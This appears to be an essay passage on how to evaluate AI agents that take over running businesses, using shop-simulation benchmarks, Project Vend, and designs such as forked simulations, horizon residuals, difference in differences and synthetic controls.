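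The closest thing to a takeover is *KiranaBench* (Churiwal, Arora and colleagues, 2026), a simulation of a small general store in Delhi. The agent gets the previous owner's shelf plan, some stock, and a credit book listing what customers owe. One model plays the manager and, separately, the three staff, and the manager learns what the staff did only from their reports. Churiwal and colleagues tested four fairly small open-weight models over three different months. They also ran the shop with a scripted shopkeeper and with no manager at all, in which case the staff carry on until the shelves are empty. The last two columns subtract each of those baselines from the reported profits:

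| Who ran the shop | Average profit over 30 days, in rupees | Compared with no manager | Compared with the scripted shopkeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted shopkeeper | +103,434 | +218,429 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | +13,683 | +128,678 | −89,751 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −3,730 | +111,265 | −107,164 |
| Nobody | −114,995 | 0 | −218,429 |
| LFM2.5-8B | −126,554 | −11,559 | −229,988 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −193,411 | −78,416 | −296,845 |

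Gemma 4 lost money but still finished 111,265 rupees ahead of an unmanaged shop, which keeps paying 4,157 rupees a day in rent, wages and other costs. This is the familiar weakness of using a frozen baseline for a shop. More surprisingly, two models did worse than the unmanaged shop. LFM2.5 soon stopped doing much, and on most later days its manager's only action was to go home. The manager in gpt-oss-20b's runs kept placing orders, and once bought the same goods from two suppliers and paid for both.

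The scripted shopkeeper is a harder test but not quite a fair one, because it reads the stock directly instead of relying on staff reports and always writes to suppliers in a language they understand. These advantages account for part of the 89,751-rupee gap for Qwen3.8.

An inherited fault can lower a successor's profit. Some customers on the credit book, for example, will never pay, and the agent has no way to chase them. The scoring counts a debt at full value for its first 30 days, at half value until day 45, and at zero after that. A bad debt that is 20 days old at the handover therefore counts in full in the opening value and at zero a month later, which reduces the successor's profit by the full amount of the debt. Subtracting the unmanaged shop's result removes this loss, since that shop inherits the same debts.

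*KiranaBench* still leaves out much of a real takeover. The simulator generates the opening position, so no predecessor made the decisions behind it. The benchmark also has no version in which the agent starts with an empty shop and the same amount of money, so an evaluator can't tell from the results whether the inherited position helped.

Some long research tasks also start from existing work. In *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), seven models each got 36 working but deliberately poor programs or other technical artifacts, and had between 2 and 12 hours to improve them. The score rates the final version from 0 to 1 relative to the starting version and an expert's version, so models get credit only for their improvements. The gap between the strongest and weakest models was 0.237 on the average of three attempts but only 0.122 on the best of three. Ranking models by their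 best run, as in *CEO-BENCH*, can therefore hide much of the difference in reliability.

### A proposal: fork the business

A simulation makes it possible to give the same running business to several successors. The following test is a proposal:

1. Let several predecessors run the simulated business, and save it on dates chosen at random. Random dates guard against regression to the mean.
2. Continue each saved copy under the new agent, under a caretaker routine that only pays bills and reorders what sold, and under a stated reference agent.
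3. Give all the copies the same random events, such as the same storms and the same customers walking in.
4. Repeat this with several sequences of events, and run each agent more than once on each sequence.
5. Value every copy in the same way at the handover and at the end.

Suppose an evaluator saves four states and continues each for 60 days. The values below are averages over the repeated runs, in thousands of dollars:

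| Saved state | Opening value | Caretaker | Reference agent | New agent | New agent against caretaker | New agent against reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady trade | 60 | 70 | 78 | 75 | +5 | −3 |
| Too much stock | 40 | 34 | 41 | 46 | +12 | +5 |
| Short of cash | 15 | 6 | 14 | 12 | +6 | −2 |
| Rising demand | 50 | 66 | 70 | 69 | +3 | −1 |
| Average | 41.25 | 44 | 50.75 | 50.5 | +6.5 | −0.25 |

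The new agent's shop gained the most, $19,000, when demand was rising, but the agent contributed least in that case. The shop that was short of cash lost $3,000 under the new agent, which was still $6,000 better than the caretaker's result. An owner with too much stock should prefer the new agent to the reference, while the other three have a slight reason to prefer the reference.

Four starting states are too few for firm conclusions. The 95% interval for the agent's average lead over the caretaker runs from about $300 to $12,700, and the agent could easily be either ahead of or behind the reference. With 16 states and the same spread, the comparison with the reference would have a margin of about $1,900 on each side. Extra runs from the same four states would help much less, because most of the uncertainty comes from how the agent's performance varies between inherited states. Such variation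 can be large enough to reverse a comparison. In *KiranaBench*, Gemma 4 earned 33,397 rupees more than Qwen3.8 in one month and 69,302 less in another.

Running both agents through the same random events also saves computation, because luck that affects them equally cancels out of the comparison. If market luck gives each result a standard deviation of $10,000 and the agent's own random choices add $4,000, the evaluator needs about a seventh as many runs as with separate events.

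Runs with the same random seed may still have different events. If a simulator takes all its random numbers from one list, an agent that orders one extra piece of market research uses up a number, and every later customer changes. Chen and colleagues avoid this in *CEO-BENCH* by giving different parts of the simulation their own lists, so paid market research always uncovers new customer groups in the same order, whatever else the agent does. It would be even safer to attach each random number to a particular date and customer, so that attracting more visitors through advertising doesn't change the ones who would have come anyway.

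The saved copy also has to be complete. Pan and colleagues built a system that restores the marketplace, the agent's files and the exact text in the model's context, and they found the model's state harder to save than the marketplace. A takeover test should normally restore the marketplace and the files but give the successor only the records the predecessor would have handed over. *SecondChance* (2026), which restarts agents just after a mistake, adds two useful precautions. It checks the restored data before the agent acts, and it has the simulated user write new replies to the new agent instead of replaying old ones.

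Pan and colleagues have so far reported using their system to search for better results, not to compare successors. They split a shop run by Qwen 3.8 Max Preview into several continuations, kept the best two at intervals, and split those again. The final value was $108,878 when they chose every five days and $93,111 when they chose every day. This single experiment suggests that the continuation that looks best after one day often doesn't do best in the long run. A takeover test should therefore last long enough for the successor to sell what it orders.

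The cost seems manageable. Claude Fable 5's best run in *CEO-BENCH* cost $265 for 500 days, or about $32 per 60 days. Running two agents twice each on every combination of four states and five sequences of events would take 80 runs of 60 days, or roughly $2,500 at that price. The evaluator should also state which software each model runs in. When Chen and colleagues moved Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol into Claude Code and Codex, two popular coding tools, both models took far fewer actions and did worse.

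### Do long operations fail because they are long?

Some long operations, such as moving a company's records to a new system, succeed only if every stage does. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose a way to tell whether an agent does worse on the whole than its performance on the parts would predict. Suppose it completes each of four stages 80% of the time when it starts them separately. Then:

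predicted success = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 41%

A success rate of 41% would therefore need no special explanation. If the agent completes the whole operation only 10% of the time, something else is going on. Peng and colleagues measure the gap with what they call the horizon residual:

horizon residual = ln(predicted success / actual success) = ln(0.41 / 0.10) = 1.41

The residual is in nats because the logarithm is natural. A residual of 1.41 nats means the agent succeeded about a quarter as often as predicted. Zero would mean the prediction was right, and a negative value would mean the agent did better on the whole operation than predicted, perhaps because it could go back and correct earlier mistakes.

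The residual is the sum of a term for each stage, which compares success from a separate start with success in full runs that had got that far. Peng and colleagues give terms of 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1 as an example, which correspond to these success rates:

| Stage | Started separately | Reached in a full run | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 65% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 80% | 49% | 0.5 |
| 3 | 80% | 44% | 0.6 |
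| 4 | 80% | 72% | 0.1 |

The biggest shortfall appears at stage 3, but its cause may lie earlier. If a new agent took over after stage 2, an evaluator reading this table might blame the new agent for a problem the previous one created in stage 1.

The residual doesn't identify a cause, because starting a stage separately (a checkpoint reset) changes several things at once. A reset may replace the agent's flawed work with correct work, clear the long history from its view, specify the next stage, and give it a new allowance of time and computation. Any of these could explain why the agent does better. *ChainSWE* mainly changed the earlier work, replacing the agent's fixes with the developers' own. To test whether the long history hurts performance, an evaluator could clear it while changing nothing else, leaving the flawed work in place.

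Two reasonable kinds of reset could give residuals with opposite signs. Peng and colleagues therefore want evaluators to choose their stages and resets before the full runs, and to call a conclusion robust only if every choice gives the same sign. They also give an example of how a cause can be misidentified. In a benchmark of very long programming tasks, none of the 71 runs in which software had compressed the agent's history succeeded, while 8.9% of the others did. Compression may have caused the failures, or it may happen most often in runs that are already going badly.

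The estimate is also imprecise when success is rare. With 50 separate attempts at each stage and five successes in 50 full runs, the standard error is about 0.45 nats by Peng and colleagues' formula for independent trials, so the true ratio of predicted to actual success could be anywhere from less than 2 to nearly 10. About nine-tenths of that uncertainty comes from the full runs, so more attempts at single stages would hardly reduce it. The method also needs stages with a clear pass or fail, which a shop's ordinary week doesn't have.

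### What the accounts of a real shop leave out

Nobody can copy a real business and run each copy under a different manager, so evidence from live businesses comes mainly from their accounts. A new venture's accounts are easier to interpret than an inherited one's because there are no old debts or loyal customers to adjust for. Accounts can show whether more money came in than went out, but not whether another manager would have done better or how much other people helped.

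Both problems arise in Project Vend. The shop moved from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, but Anthropic says the first and second phases weren't cleanly separated because it kept changing the setup. It also published profits for all the locations combined. Anthropic thinks that making the agent follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before quoting them, was one of the most effective changes. That is plausible, but the shop also got better tools and newer models around the same time.

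People also did much of the work. They delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and approved purchases. Suppose a shop like this makes a profit of $900 a week before labour costs, and people spend 30 hours a week helping it. At $25 an hour, their time is worth $750, which leaves a profit of $150.

Help with decisions is harder to value in money. At one point the shop's agents were about to agree to sell a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. An employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts, and the agents dropped the plan. The accounts show no loss, but the employee deserves the credit for that. An evaluator should therefore log every human intervention and what the agent was about to do beforehand.

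Andon Labs, which helped set up Project Vend, later opened Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco. Bloomberg Law's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports that an agent called Luna chooses the stock and sets the prices. Despite the headline, the shop was new when Luna began running it. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) adds that Luna hired two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs formally employs with guaranteed pay. If Andon Labs would pay them even in a bad month, the shop's survival is weak evidence that Luna runs it well.

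Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told Lichtenberg, "I don't actually think humans can do much better" at running the vending machine. Testing that claim would require a person to run a similar machine. Petersson also suggested that large companies let an AI run a "shadow copy" of the business alongside the real one. A shadow copy would work well for decisions that don't change what happens next, such as forecasts of next month's sales. It can't show whether a lower price would have brought in more customers, because no customer sees its prices.

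### Comparison groups for live takeovers

There seems to be no published case yet of an AI agent taking over an established business while similar businesses kept their old managers. A company with many branches could create one. The simplest way is to hand branches to the agent in stages and in random order, so that the branches still waiting show what would have happened without it.

Suppose a chain has 12 shops and hands three over to an agent each month, in random order. In the first month, the agent's three shops average a profit of $11,000, and the other nine average $9,500. Because the order is random, the $1,500 difference is a fair estimate of the agent's effect, though with only three shops it could be largely due to chance. The chain should also keep a few shops out of the scheme so that it still has a comparison group after the last handover.

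This design assumes that the agent's shops don't affect the others. If an agent's shop takes $1,000 of profit from a nearby branch that the agent doesn't run, one gains $1,000 and the other loses $1,000. The comparison then shows a benefit of $2,000, although the chain as a whole has gained nothing. The design also assumes that managers don't behave differently while they wait, for example by letting stock run down before they leave.

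Often the owner has already chosen which shops to hand over. The evaluator can then compare how much the two groups changed, a method called difference in differences:

effect = (change in shops handed over) − (change in other shops)

Suppose average profit rose from $8,000 to $11,000 in the shops that the agent took over, and from $10,000 to $12,000 in the others. The agent's estimated effect on average profit is then $3,000 − $2,000 = $1,000, assuming that both groups would have risen by the same amount without the agent. If both groups would have grown by the same percentage, the first would have reached $9,600 without the agent, and the estimated effect is $1,400. The evaluator should choose between these assumptions before seeing the results.

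Similar trends before the handover make the assumption more believable but can't prove it. The assumption is most doubtful when the owner handed over the shops that had just had their worst month, since those shops would probably have recovered faster than the rest even without the agent.

Handovers at different times can cause a subtler error. Suppose the agent improves with practice and adds another $500 a month to each shop it runs. If the evaluator compares shops that change hands in April with shops that changed hands in January, the January shops' continuing improvement makes the agent look $500 worse than it is. The comparison group should include only shops that the agent has not yet taken over.

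When an agent takes over only one shop, the evaluator can build a synthetic control, which is a weighted mixture of other shops that matches the shop's past results. Suppose the shop used to make $10,000 a month, while shop B made $8,000 and shop C made $13,000. A mixture of 60% B and 40% C also makes $10,000. After the handover, B makes $9,000 and C makes $14,000, so the mixture makes $11,000. If the agent's shop makes $12,500, the estimated effect of the handover is $1,500 a month.

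Many mixtures would match the shop's results for one month by coincidence, so the mixture should match them over a long period that includes busy and quiet seasons. The method assumes that the same mixture would have kept matching if the agent had not taken over, and that nothing else affected only one of the shops, such as roadworks outside its door.

To judge whether $1,500 could be luck, the evaluator can repeat the calculation for each shop that did not change hands, treating it as if it had. If four of ten such shops show a gap of $1,500 or more, the result is weak evidence that the agent made a difference. If none does, the agent's shop has the largest gap of the 11, which would still happen by chance about 9% of the time.

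Anthropic could have used a simple version of these methods in Project Vend by changing one location at a time. With shops in only three cities, the results would still have been uncertain, but a jump in London's profits in the week it got a new model would have been better evidence of the model's effect than a rise in combined profits.
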